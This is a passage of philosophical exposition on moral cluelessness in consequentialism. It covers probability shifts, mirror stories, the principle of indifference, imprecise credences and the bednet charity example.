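Shiller measures the difference between two acts by their *probability shift*. Start with a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as "genocide in the next century" and "no genocide in the next century". For each outcome, take the difference between its probability given one act and its probability given the other, ignoring the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

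$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|P_A(o_i) - P_B(o_i)\right|$$

Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance. The sum is halved because it counts every change twice, once where an outcome gains probability and once where others lose it. A coin with a 60% chance of heads differs from a fair coin by 0.1 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so the sum is 0.2 and the shift is 0.1. The shift is 0 if both acts give every outcome the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

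The answer depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes. Imagine one die that lands only on 1, 3 or 5, and another that lands only on 2, 4 or 6, each with equal chances. If the list has a separate entry for each number, the shift between the dice is 1. If it has only "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5 or 6", each entry has a chance of one third with either die, and the shift is 0. Merging entries can lower the shift but never raise it.

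Shiller is interested in broad groups that differ in moral, political or cultural ways people would notice when comparing two histories. If buying one brand of cereal instead of another produced a shift of 0.02 on the genocide list, Shiller would call its effects massive, but a shift of 10<sup>−20</sup> would not count.

### The argument from large samples

Shiller's argument has three main premises:

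1. Large random samples from one population tend to resemble that population.
2. The futures that an ordinary act leaves open are, in their broad features, like a random sample of all the futures that were open before.
3. If chance events are common, each act leaves open a very large number of futures.

The sets of futures that two alternative acts leave open therefore almost certainly have nearly the same mix of good and bad, because both sets resemble the population they came from. As a result, the acts differ very little on any broad list of outcomes.

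The premise about samples is ordinary statistics, but it holds only if the sample is large compared with the number of groups. Five hundred people can't represent a population that divides into billions of groups. Shiller therefore estimates how many levels of value the future could have. Rating every second of an eighty-year life from −2,000 to 2,000 allows about 10<sup>13</sup> different totals for one life, and about 10<sup>31</sup> for a future of a quintillion lives. A deck of cards has about 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders. If a fair shuffle can produce any of them, and each leads to a different future, there are about 10<sup>36</sup> futures for every level of value.

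These numbers depend on real chance. In a deterministic world, each shuffle has only one possible result, and a fully specified act leaves open only one future. Shiller concedes that shuffling cards and sorting chromosomes may not be perfectly fair chance processes, but much weaker sources of chance would be enough. One fifty-fifty chance event per person per month would, within about four years, produce more possible futures than there are sociologically distinct histories of a million societies over 10,000 years.

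The claim that the remaining futures are like a random sample is easier to doubt, because the act, the laws of nature and the past together determine which ones remain. Shiller claims only that the selection is "effectively random", meaning that, judged in advance, it is no more likely to be biased than a random draw. For example, the first thousand people whose Social Security numbers appear in the digits of pi would make a good sample for a political poll, because pi has nothing to do with politics.

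Effective randomness requires that each selected future be no more likely to contain, say, a genocide than a randomly drawn one. Someone who has no idea which way an act pushes history can grant that. But it also requires independence, meaning that learning that one selected future contains a genocide must tell us nothing about the others beyond what it tells us about the whole population of futures. This is harder to grant because futures share their early history. If an act changes who wins an election next year, all the futures in which the same candidate wins have the same government for several years. A large number of futures related in this way can be little better than a small random sample.

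A huge number of futures makes the shift tiny only if enough of them are independent. If two acts each leave open *n* independent futures, the frequency of an outcome with an even chance will typically differ between them by about 0.7/√*n*. With 10<sup>67</sup> independent futures, the difference is around 10<sup>−34</sup>. If the futures instead fall into 10,000 independent clusters, and all the futures in a cluster have the same outcome, the difference is 0.007, about a third of the shift that Shiller would call massive.

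Shiller defends independence by arguing that routine acts affect history through coincidences, much as the starting position of one die affects how a cupful of shaken dice will land. The possible effects of such acts also spread over very different histories. For Angie's survival to make a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century much more likely, its effects would have to lean that way on average in 735, in 951 and in 1429, both in histories where Christianity flourished and in histories where Manichaeism replaced it as Europe's main religion. Angie's descendants would have been no more prone to tyranny than anyone else's, so it is hard to see what would sustain such a bias. The argument is persuasive over two thousand years, but less so over the first few decades, when the histories have had little time to diverge.

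### Two biased coins

Shiller illustrates how a bias wears off with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone picks a coin and tosses it. If it lands on its favored side, they toss the same coin again, and if it lands on the other side, they switch coins. The chance that toss number *n* shows the starting coin's favored side is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(0.96)^n$$

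because each toss multiplies the starting coin's influence by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

| Toss | Chance of the starting coin's favored side | Shift between the two starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 50.8% | 0.017 |
| 200 | 50.01% | 0.0003 |

In the preprint, Shiller puts the shift after 100 tosses below 0.01. With either starting coin, the chance is about 0.008 away from even, but the difference between the two starts is twice that. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the starting coin's influence still shrinks to almost nothing.

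The influence fades because every bias in the model can reverse. Suppose that before each toss there is a 2% chance that someone permanently glues the current coin to the table with its favored side up. The side favored by the starting coin then ends up on top about 67% of the time, and the shift stays at about 0.34 however long the game goes on. Human extinction would be one such permanent outcome.

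Shiller replies that no one can foresee irreversible effects from routine acts, and that such effects seldom appear in hindsight. But in hindsight we see only one history, from which we can learn little about how an act changed the probabilities. A routine act that isn't itself irreversible can also have a lasting effect if it changes the odds for a while and something else then makes the result permanent.

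### Butterflies and tornadoes

Similar fading can occur without any real chance. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park considers a deterministic world in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado hits Texas a month later. Park defends two claims that seem to conflict: the tornado very probably would not have occurred if the butterfly had not flapped, yet the probability of the tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

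There are countless slightly different ways for a butterfly to flap its wings. Hold the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was, and each way of flapping leads by strict law either to the tornado or to no tornado. In a chaotic system, nearly identical states soon grow far apart. The states that began with a flap therefore spread out over all the kinds of weather that are possible, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. The states that began without a flap spread out in the same way. Mathematicians call this *mixing*. For any two broadly described events, *A* now and *B* at a later time *t*, it means that

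$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P(B_t \mid A_0) = P(B)$$

so that knowing about *A* eventually tells us nothing about *B*. Mixing alone doesn't guarantee this for a change confined to one butterfly. Park argues that it holds anyway if changing the flap can change the tornado at all, provided that the parts of the system influence one another closely enough.

Suppose that one in a thousand ways of flapping leads to a tornado at that place and time, and so does one in a thousand ways of staying still. The butterfly's actual flap was one that led to a tornado, but 999 in 1,000 of the ways it could have stayed still lead to none. Park compares changing the flap to re-rolling dice. The tornado depends on the flap because tornadoes are rare. Sunshine in the Mojave desert is common, so a re-roll would probably have produced it anyway.

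Park contrasts the flap with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but here that is because the tornado will come no matter how, or whether, he sneezes. So an unchanged probability can mean that an event has no influence, or that its influence is too erratic to favor either result.

A particular dictator is like a particular tornado, since almost any change a few centuries earlier would have prevented his birth. Whether something as terrible would have happened without him depends on how common such disasters were among possible histories. If they were common, killing his ancestor Angie would probably have replaced one disaster with another.

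This assumes that history mixes, which nobody has shown. Park treats weather as approximately chaotic and allows for a changing climate, because different starting points can converge on the same moving pattern. Human history might never converge this way if some outcomes are permanent. Small disturbances also may not grow in the first place. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) calls the "Butterfly in China" argument a fallacy, on the ground that small disturbances affect large events only under specific conditions. If so, many wing flaps may be more like the sneeze, though conception provides such a condition for human acts.

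### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

To say that the trip for milk was objectively better than staying at home, a consequentialist has to compare what happened with what *would* have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is usually no fact about what would have happened in the long run. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If coin tosses are a matter of chance, the next coin somebody tossed might have landed either way had you gone to the pub, so Hájek thinks it is simply false that it would have landed heads. The same goes for which sperm would have reached an egg, and for everything the resulting child would have done.

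Determinism doesn't solve the problem, because "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify how you would have gone. You might have walked in 17 milliseconds past a given second, or 18, and the difference could change who was later born. Hare (2011) makes the same point in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, using a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The exact force of a spin determines where the wheel stops. If nobody spins it, there is no fact about which color would have come up, because nothing settles how hard the spin would have been.

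Greaves holds that, under determinism, a precisely enough described act has a definite future. Hájek replies that the future depends on the state of the whole world, and that an exact description of one person entering a pub covers only a tiny part of it. Keeping everything else as it actually was is difficult, because in a deterministic world, getting that person to the pub takes either a small breach of the laws of nature or a different past all the way back to the Big Bang. Hájek doubts that there is a single correct way to make either change. A consequentialist could stipulate one, but it would be odd for right and wrong to depend on a stipulation.

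Precision also brings a problem that Hájek calls clumsiness. Even if God told you that arriving at 17 milliseconds would lead to a wonderful future and arriving at 18 to a terrible one, you couldn't control your legs well enough to be sure of arriving at 17.

Some philosophers accept brute facts about what would have happened. One reason to accept them is that "this coin will land heads" can apparently be true before the toss, so perhaps "it would have landed heads" can be true of a toss that never takes place. Hájek answers that a prediction eventually comes true or false, whereas nothing ever happens to settle a claim about a coin that nobody tossed. Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, adds that we couldn't know such facts if they existed, so we would often not know whether regret was fitting, even in cases where we clearly do know.

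If there are no such facts, Lenman's problem changes. He says that people can't know which act has the better consequences, but on Hájek's view there is often no fact about which act does. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, had already concluded that standard act consequentialism cannot work without these facts. Hare draws the subtler conclusion that what a fully informed and benevolent observer would want you to do can differ from what you have most reason to do.

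Hájek's remedy is for consequentialists to rank acts by expected value, using either objective chances or credences. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. In advance, it is true only that billions of people might die, not that they would, yet the act is plainly terrible because the chance is one half. Chances are also steadier than outcomes. Arriving at the pub a millisecond later should make little or no difference to the chance that a future Hitler is born.

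### How much has to fade

A small difference in chance can still outweigh a carton of milk if enough is at stake. Provided that the list sorts futures by their value, the probability shift sets a limit on how far apart two acts can be in expected value:

$$|EV(A) - EV(B)| \leq \text{shift} \times (V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{worst}})$$

Suppose the best and worst futures differ by 50 million lives. A probability shift of 0.017, as between the two coins after 100 tosses, could then make an expected difference of up to 850,000 lives. If the milk is worth a millionth of a life, the shift has to be below 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> to guarantee that the later effects don't outweigh it. Shiller's argument would easily yield a shift that small if nearly all the possible futures were independent, but not if they fell into a few thousand clusters. So the probabilities of broad outcomes very likely converge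 over many centuries, but it is much less clear that they converge quickly enough for the milk to determine which act is better.

Even complete convergence would leave the range of possible outcomes as wide as before. Either act could still be followed by peace or by genocide, with each outcome as likely after one act as after the other, so convergence doesn't help someone who judges acts by their actual results.

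Convergence does not restore the same people either. If Richard had killed Angie, none of her descendants could have existed, so on a list that sorts futures by who is alive, the probabilities would shift by at least the chance that her line would have survived. The trip for milk is more like the butterfly's flap. Each sperm may have about the same tiny chance of fertilizing the egg whether or not the driver goes out, so the trip may barely change any particular child's chance of being born. But if the trip delays the parents, the child they then conceive would very probably not have existed without it. After a century or two, the same is true of nearly everyone alive. There may be no fact about who would have lived in their place, but it would almost certainly have been other people.

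## Simple cluelessness and the appeal to symmetry

Shiller's argument that the effects of an act fade depends on how history works, and especially on how many independent futures are possible. Greaves defends consequentialists without relying on claims about how history works. She accepts that an act's long-run effects are enormous and that, about half the time, the act that looked better will turn out worse. But she argues that these effects make no difference to which act is *subjectively* better, because the agent has no reason to expect them to be better for one act than the other.

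### Mirror stories

Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long series of delays and conceptions, to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but *not* helping her might lead to one through the same kind of chain. Greaves thinks that every story in which helping leads to the dictator has a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. A reasonable person should therefore have the same credence in both.

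Call that credence *p*, and let *D* be the future with the dictator and *N* the future without. The two stories together change the expected advantage of helping by

$$p\,[V(D) - V(N)] + p\,[V(N) - V(D)] = 0$$

If *p* is one in a million and the dictator would kill ten million people, the first story lowers the expected value of helping by ten lives and the second raises it by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to every other unforeseeable effect, good or bad, so only the foreseeable effects determine which act has the higher expected value.

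"Foreseeable" has a slightly wider meaning here than usual. It includes any effect that the agent has clear overall reason to think is more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is unlikely either way. If holding the old lady's arm makes her a little less likely to trip on the curb, that counts in favor of helping, even though she probably wouldn't have tripped without help.

In the earlier example, an act had a foreseen benefit of 1 and 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Its chance of being objectively better was only 50.4%, but its expected advantage is

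$$1 + 10{,}000 \times \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)\right] = 1$$

Both figures are right. The act turns out better slightly more often than worse, by about 80.2 on average when it is better and about 79.4 when it is worse. Together, these small differences give an average gain of exactly 1. The average gain would be the same if the later effects came in clusters, because clustering doesn't move their average away from zero.

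Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that people are even more clueless about expected value than about actual results, because working out an act's expected value means estimating the value of everything that might follow. Greaves replies that comparing two acts only requires estimating the difference between their expected values, and the mirror stories contribute nothing to that difference.

Greaves's reply also deals with Lenman's Hitler example if consequentialists judge acts by their expected consequences. Starting the Holocaust would foreseeably kill millions of people, and nobody had reason to expect its later effects to outweigh those deaths. The reply doesn't help consequentialists who judge acts by their actual consequences.

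### Prisoners and coins

In *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, Norcross (1990) had already defended ignoring unforeseeable effects, using an example about two prisoners. A dictator you have reason to trust lets you decide whether one prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin toss determines whether the other, Jones, shares Smith's fate or gets the opposite one, and you never learn how the coin landed. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 people in expectation, and choosing death saves 0.5.

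With only two prisoners, sparing Smith can't turn out worse than condemning him, but it can if a third prisoner, Wilson, has his own coin. If both coins land tails, which has a one in four chance, sparing Smith kills Jones and Wilson, while condemning him would have saved them both. Sparing Smith still saves two people in expectation, compared with one if he is condemned. Norcross then supposes that the fates of seven million other prisoners depend on the decision about Smith. If each has a separate coin, sparing Smith has only about a 50.015% chance of saving more people overall. It still saves one more in expectation, and Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear as it was with two prisoners.

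Lenman remarks that the foreseeable effects are a drop in the ocean. Norcross answers that an Allied soldier arriving at Auschwitz would still have a reason to prevent one last murder, even though one life can seem trivial next to seven million. This is a good reply, because being saved is worth as much to Smith whatever happens to everyone else.

Lenman also objects that knowing an act makes no difference is nothing like having no idea whether it will be wonderful or catastrophic, yet both count as zero in an expected value calculation. The two do feel different, and someone in the second position should badly want more information. But if none is available, the difference doesn't seem to give a reason to favor either act.

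The prisoners' case is easier than ordinary life because the probabilities come from the coins, and everyone knows that a tossed coin lands heads about half the time. We have no comparable basis for assigning a probability that a kindness will lead to a dictator. Norcross concedes that the example doesn't exactly match our position with regard to the future, and a consequentialist needs some other reason for giving the mirror stories equal credence.

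### The principle of indifference

That reason is usually the *principle of indifference*. Suppose that *Q*<sub>1</sub> to *Q*<sub>n</sub> are possibilities of which at most one is true, and that someone's evidence gives no more reason to believe any of them than any other. If *Q* is the claim that one of them is true, and *C* is a credence function that this person could reasonably have, the principle requires that

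$$C(Q_i \mid Q) = C(Q_j \mid Q)$$

for every pair of them. For example, if you know that someone is about to toss a coin, but have no idea whether the coin is fair, your credence in heads should be ½.

Without some such principle, a person could be 90% confident that helping will lead to the dictator, admit to having no reason for thinking so, and still not be making a mistake. Having *roughly* equal credence in the mirror stories is also not enough, because small imbalances add up across many effects. If someone's credence that each of the 10,000 later effects will be bad were 50.01% instead of 50%, their combined expected value would be −2, which outweighs the foreseen benefit.

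Lenman objects that the principle of indifference is false. The usual argument is the *problem of multiple partitions*. A partition divides up the possibilities so that exactly one is true, and the principle gives different probabilities for different partitions.

Greaves illustrates the problem with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. You know only that each book on the shelf has a cover of a single color. Either the book is red or it isn't, and you have no evidence either way, so your credence that it is red should apparently be ½. But the cover is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, and you have no evidence about which, so the same credence should apparently be ⅕, which contradicts the first answer.

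There is no single natural list of colors, since turquoise could be a separate color or a kind of blue. This is a problem for the view that only the list of colors divides the possibilities naturally. Greaves suggests that the principle may not apply to the book.

This reply works less well for quantities that vary continuously, because several ways of measuring them can seem equally natural. Suppose you know only that a driver covered 60 kilometers in between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over the times, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is ½. But the driver's average speed was between 30 and 60 kilometers per hour, and a trip of less than an hour and a half means a speed above 40, so if you spread your credence evenly over the speeds, the chance is ⅔.

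Greaves reports a widespread consensus that such cases are a reason to abandon the principle. Many of the philosophers who reject it think credences should come from knowledge of frequencies or physical mechanisms, not from a lack of evidence. Roger White has suggested instead that the principle is true but that people are too quick to call their evidence symmetric. Greaves finds this persuasive but doesn't think it changes much here, since one would still have to work out which evidence is symmetric.

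### A restricted principle

Greaves replies to Lenman that the problem of multiple partitions refutes only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Nearly every true principle is a special case of a more general false one, so refuting the general principle doesn't show that every restricted version is false. She thinks people recognize some cases in which indifference is the right attitude, such as the unknown coin, even if nobody can yet say what these cases have in common.

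Greaves also argues that medicine depends on this kind of reasoning. Drawing conclusions from a trial requires some initial credences, and statisticians often spread these evenly. For example, someone who starts with equal credence in every possible cure rate and sees a drug cure 8 patients out of 10 should be 75% confident that it will cure the next one. She says that someone who refused to make any such assumption would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

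This example probably won't convince everyone. Some statisticians test treatments without assigning credences to hypotheses at all, and Greaves says she sides with their opponents. Starting credences also matter less as a trial gets larger, so after a thousand patients two doctors who started with rather different views will nearly agree. Nobody can run a trial on the ripple effects of an act, so the starting credences about them never get corrected. The unknown coin is a better comparison, because there too one has to decide without any results.

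The mirror stories seem less vulnerable to the partition problem than the book is. The problem arises for the book because one can divide "not red" into green, blue and yellow while leaving "red" whole. If someone divides "helping leads to the dictator" into versions involving a missed bus, a delayed train and a chance meeting, the same three versions exist for "not helping leads to the dictator", so equal credence in all six still gives each side half. One could divide only one side, but there would be no reason to.

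This explains why the dictator case looks safer, but it isn't a general rule for when indifference is appropriate. Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions for most of the cases that matter. Her verdict on the old lady rests on a clear intuition that the two kinds of story deserve equal credence. It is hard to disagree when the effects depend only on timing, because nobody could give a reason why a child conceived three seconds later should be more likely to become a tyrant.

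### Doing without the principle, or refusing to

Hájek is sceptical of Greaves's appeal to indifference even in simple cases like this one, and would rather rely on objective chances. Many philosophers accept the principle that if you know the chance of something, your credence should equal it, and that if you don't, your credence should be an average of the chances you think possible. So if you could know that an act improves the chances, you wouldn't need to appeal to indifference at all.

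Hájek compares an act's consequences to balls falling through a Galton board, an upright board with rows of staggered pegs. Each ball bounces left or right at every peg it hits, so nobody can predict where it will land. But many balls dropped from one point form a bell-shaped heap beneath it, and moving that point to the left moves the heap left too. On a board with 10,000 rows, moving the release point by one step would barely affect which side of the board a given ball lands on, but it would shift the average by a full step. Hájek thinks people can be almost certain that the consequences of serial killing are similarly shifted towards the bad compared with those of donating to Oxfam.

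The comparison shows how someone can know which of two acts has better prospects without knowing where either will lead. But people can check that the pegs on a Galton board don't favor either side by inspecting the board and watching the balls. They have no comparable evidence about the next thousand years. Someone who claims that the long-run effects don't favor either act has to rely on an argument such as Shiller's or fall back on something like the principle of indifference.

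Elinor Mason takes nearly the opposite view in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). Under Mason's version of the principle, people should treat unforeseeable consequences as canceling out. Mason agrees that nobody can defend this independently, but argues that practical rationality can't do without it. Even an entirely selfish person who takes a later train may set off events that ruin or enrich them years afterwards. If such possibilities made sensible choice impossible, they would do so for everybody, not just for consequentialists.

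Mason suggests treating the principle as the philosopher P. F. Strawson treated inductive reasoning, which infers from what people have observed to what they haven't. Strawson thought that reasoning this way was part of what it means to be rational, and so needed no further justification. This is a good answer to someone who rejects consequentialism for relying on the principle but then relies on it when choosing a train. It helps less with the partition problem. Rationality can't require a credence of both ½ and ⅕ that the book is red, so the version of the principle that people can't do without must be a restricted one, and Strawson's approach gives no way to identify it.

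Burch-Brown relies instead on statistics, which can support a strategy even when the results of each act are unpredictable. Strategies in *Clues for Consequentialists* include following a rule, trying to maximize expected value and developing a character trait. A strategy doesn't have to aim at good results. For example, someone who is affectionate towards a friend acts out of love, but a consequentialist can still recommend being that kind of person.

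The argument uses the law of large numbers, which says that the average result of many trials gets close to the expected result. To apply it, Burch-Brown has to assume that the consequences of actions behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution. Dice and the climate behave this way because many small influences cancel out, though Burch-Brown acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly when this happens.

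Even if the assumption is true, we can't learn from the law what the expected result is. Someone can discover that a die is loaded by rolling it a thousand times, but nobody has seen all the results of even a single act of kindness. People have seen what tends to follow from honesty or cruelty over years and perhaps generations, which gives them good reason to prefer some strategies based on those effects. To extend that preference to all later consequences, they still have to assume that the unobserved effects don't, on balance, favor the alternatives.

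### Whether any real choice is simple

Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, for every story about one act's indirect effects, there is an equally plausible story in which the alternative act has those effects instead. In complex cluelessness, there are real but conflicting reasons to expect a systematic effect. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

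The example of the old lady gives some reason to doubt that the line is sharp. Helping her is a kindness, and people who see it or benefit from it may be kinder to others. She may also feel more confident and cross more roads on her own, which could be good or bad for her. Not helping her is much less likely to have these effects. The two acts are therefore not perfectly symmetrical, and we can't dismiss even very slight imbalances, because they can outweigh a small benefit.

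One possible reply is to apply the distinction to effects instead of whole acts. The effects of kindness on other people's behavior may be foreseeable, or there may be conflicting reasons to expect different ones. The effects of a three-second delay on which sperm fertilizes an egg are still symmetric, so a consequentialist can leave them out of the comparison however the other effects are treated. This seems to preserve most of what Greaves needs against Lenman, whose argument relies on changes in who is born. But it leaves open whether any act has only symmetric unforeseeable effects, so a consequentialist who sets aside the effects of delays may still not know which act is subjectively better.

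The boundary can also depend on what the agent chooses to investigate. Suppose a donor has one free evening to research how a donation would affect either local hospitals or local schools. The hospital evidence would favor giving, and the school evidence would favor keeping the money. The effect the donor doesn't investigate remains unforeseeable and doesn't count, so whether the donor may keep the money can depend on an arbitrary choice of what to read. Christopher Jay objects to subjective consequentialism on this ground. *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance* (2022) answers that the variation is innocuous because it results from what may be the best strategy for people with limited time and knowledge. That seems right, since any standard that depends on the agent's evidence will give different verdicts when the evidence is different.

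### Symmetric evidence and values that can cancel

Greaves's reply requires the evidence to be symmetric, so that each story about the acts' knock-on effects deserves exactly as much credence as the same story with the acts swapped. Being unable to say which act will do better is not enough, because this can also happen when the arguments on each side are quite different and nobody knows how to weigh them.

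The quantity being averaged must also be able to take both positive and negative values. A future with the dictator counts against helping in one story and in favor of it in the other, so the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel. Equal credence in the mirror stories makes the average net effect of the ripples zero, but it does not reduce the average *magnitude* of that net effect, which was about 80 in the example with 10,000 later effects.

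## Complex cluelessness, where the reasons conflict

Paying for bednets, like almost any act, changes who is born by altering when people conceive. As with helping an old lady across the road, these effects are symmetric, in that we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad. But bednets also stop children from dying of malaria, which may change the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that larger populations are good and that they are bad, and the two sets of arguments are not symmetric.

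Greaves counts a choice as a case of complex cluelessness if it meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
2. There are some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

### The bednet case

The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated nets, and when Greaves wrote, it consistently ranked near the top in comparisons of how much good charities do per dollar. The standard calculation counted only the deaths prevented among children under five. It counted each as perhaps sixty more years of life and left out any effects those years would have.

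A child who survives adds one person to the population and may later have children. But parents who expect their children to live often choose to have fewer. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reports that the Gates Foundation expects fewer child deaths to mean smaller populations, while some studies find that births fall by less than deaths do. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so their results are hard to combine.

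Even if the donor knew which way the population would change, it would be unclear whether the change was good. More people put more strain on land, water and wildlife. They also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think an additional life worth living is good in itself. The political scientist Emily Clough worries that governments may provide less health care, and citizens may demand less of it, when foreign donors pay. Greaves thinks the indirect harms of the nets might exceed the value of the lives saved, but that nobody can be confident they do.

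The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the opposing arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the old lady did. The argument that the world is overpopulated relies on evidence about natural resources, while the argument against relies on theories of innovation and of the value of extra lives. No plausible principle requires a credence of ½ in every claim that people can't settle. Even with equal credences, the effects would cancel only if they were the same size. For example, a 50% chance of gaining 80 and a 50% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10.

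### Using a range of probabilities

If the evidence doesn't favor one credence over its neighbors, perhaps a rational person should remain neutral between them. Philosophers call this having *imprecise credences* and represent it with a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

Suppose a donation has a foreseen benefit of 1 and a long-run effect of either +100 or −100, and that keeping the money is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of the good long-run effect, the expected advantage of giving is

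$$1 + 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 99$$

If the donor's evidence allows any *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, this advantage ranges from −39 to 41. Giving is better when *p* is above 0.495 and worse when it is below.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing with a set of probability functions:

- On the *liberal* rule, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function in the set.
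- On the *restrictive* rule, an act is permissible only if no other act has a higher expected value on any function in the set.
- On the *supervaluational* rule, which borrows from a theory of vague language, an act is definitely permissible if no other act beats it on any function. It is definitely impermissible if, on each function, something beats it. Otherwise there is no definite fact about whether it is permissible.

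On the liberal rule, the donor may give or keep the money. On the restrictive rule, both choices are wrong. On the supervaluational rule, it is indefinite whether giving is permissible, and also indefinite whether keeping the money is.

Greaves judges these rules partly by how well they explain the discomfort that such choices cause. Some people give nothing because they want more confidence that their money will do good, and others hedge by giving less than they might. The liberal rule doesn't seem to explain this discomfort. Most people in the position of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay, would just pick one and feel fine. If both of the donor's options are permissible, it is hard to see why the donor should feel any worse. The restrictive rule has a similar problem, because if every option is equally forbidden, the donor might as well pick at random. Greaves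 finds the supervaluational rule more promising, since the donor wants to do what is permissible and there is no definite fact about what that is.

The liberal rule may explain more than this, because the donor's options aren't tied. One more wisp of hay on either pile would settle the ass's choice. If the foreseen benefit of the donation doubled from 1 to 2, the range would be −38 to 42, and giving would still be better on some functions and worse on others. Giving would be better on every function only if the foreseen benefit exceeded 40. A donor who knows that doubling the foreseen benefit would make no difference has a reason to feel uneasy, and the ass has no such reason.

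### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen applies the liberal rule, usually called *maximality*, to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life with bed nets cost about $4,500 on average, so it seems obvious that the Against Malaria Foundation does more good.

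Saving a life is better than granting a wish if other things are equal, but Mogensen argues that they aren't. Either donation could slightly change the chance of human extinction, for example by affecting population, the environment and the pace of invention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of 10<sup>−16</sup> in the probability of extinction matters at least as much as one life. Nobody can rule out that paying for nets raises or lowers the probability by that much.

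Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of probability functions will include some on which donating to Make-A-Wish has a higher expected value than donating to the malaria charity. If so, maximality doesn't require someone who cares only about the impartial good to prefer either one. Mogensen can't prove that the set must be this wide and relies on the intuition that the evidence is very poor. The conclusion is also conditional. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but doesn't know of a plausible decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

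Other rules have problems too. One is to choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example above, this rule forbids giving, since −39 is lower than 0, and Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but is not required. Another is to permit only acts that are best on at least one function in the set. With two options this agrees with maximality, but with more it can be stricter. If nets did harm by adding to the population, for instance, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than granting a wish. Perhaps, on every function where the wish beats the nets, something else beats the wish, which would be enough to exclude Make-A-Wish. But family planning programs may have doubtful side effects too, and Mogensen leaves the question open.

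### The case for a single number

Orthodox decision theorists would reject the range. On their view, a rational person settles by whatever means on one credence function, which determines the expected values. Two people with the same evidence may settle on different numbers, but neither has any special difficulty deciding how to act. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct.

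Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people manage to choose. Greaves suggests that donors who feel paralyzed may be taking the arbitrariness too seriously, or that the three conditions for complex cluelessness don't identify what really bothers them.

The philosopher Adam Elga has a more direct argument against imprecise credences. Suppose your credence that it will rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and you know that someone will offer you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever happens. But the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, so maximality permits you to refuse both and miss a certain gain of $5. Someone with a single credence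 would always accept at least one, because the first bet is favorable if the chance of rain is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4.

A defender of maximality can call the double refusal irrational only by denying that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. Denying this isn't absurd, since people often hold themselves to plans, but it means that the rule for single choices isn't enough to judge a series.

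Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, explains cluelessness as *credal fragility*. A credence is fragile if its holder expects further evidence or thought to change it a lot. Suppose the donor's credence in the good long-run effect is 0.5, but a year's research would move it to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Giving now has an expected value of 1. A donor who did the research first would give only if the credence rose to 0.7, for an expected value of ½ × 41 + ½ × 0 = 20.5. The research is therefore worth 19.5, far more than the foreseen benefit of the donation, so giving without it understandably feels uncomfortable. But if no research is possible, the donor should act on the best guess and give.

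This explains well why people want to find out more, but it is less satisfying about the best guess itself. A donor should give if their credence is 0.5 but not if it is 0.49, because the expected value is then −1. Few people could say why their credence was 0.5 rather than 0.49. The ends of a range are arbitrary too, but that usually matters less, because any range that extends well to either side of 0.495 gives the same result.

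### Consequences nobody has thought of

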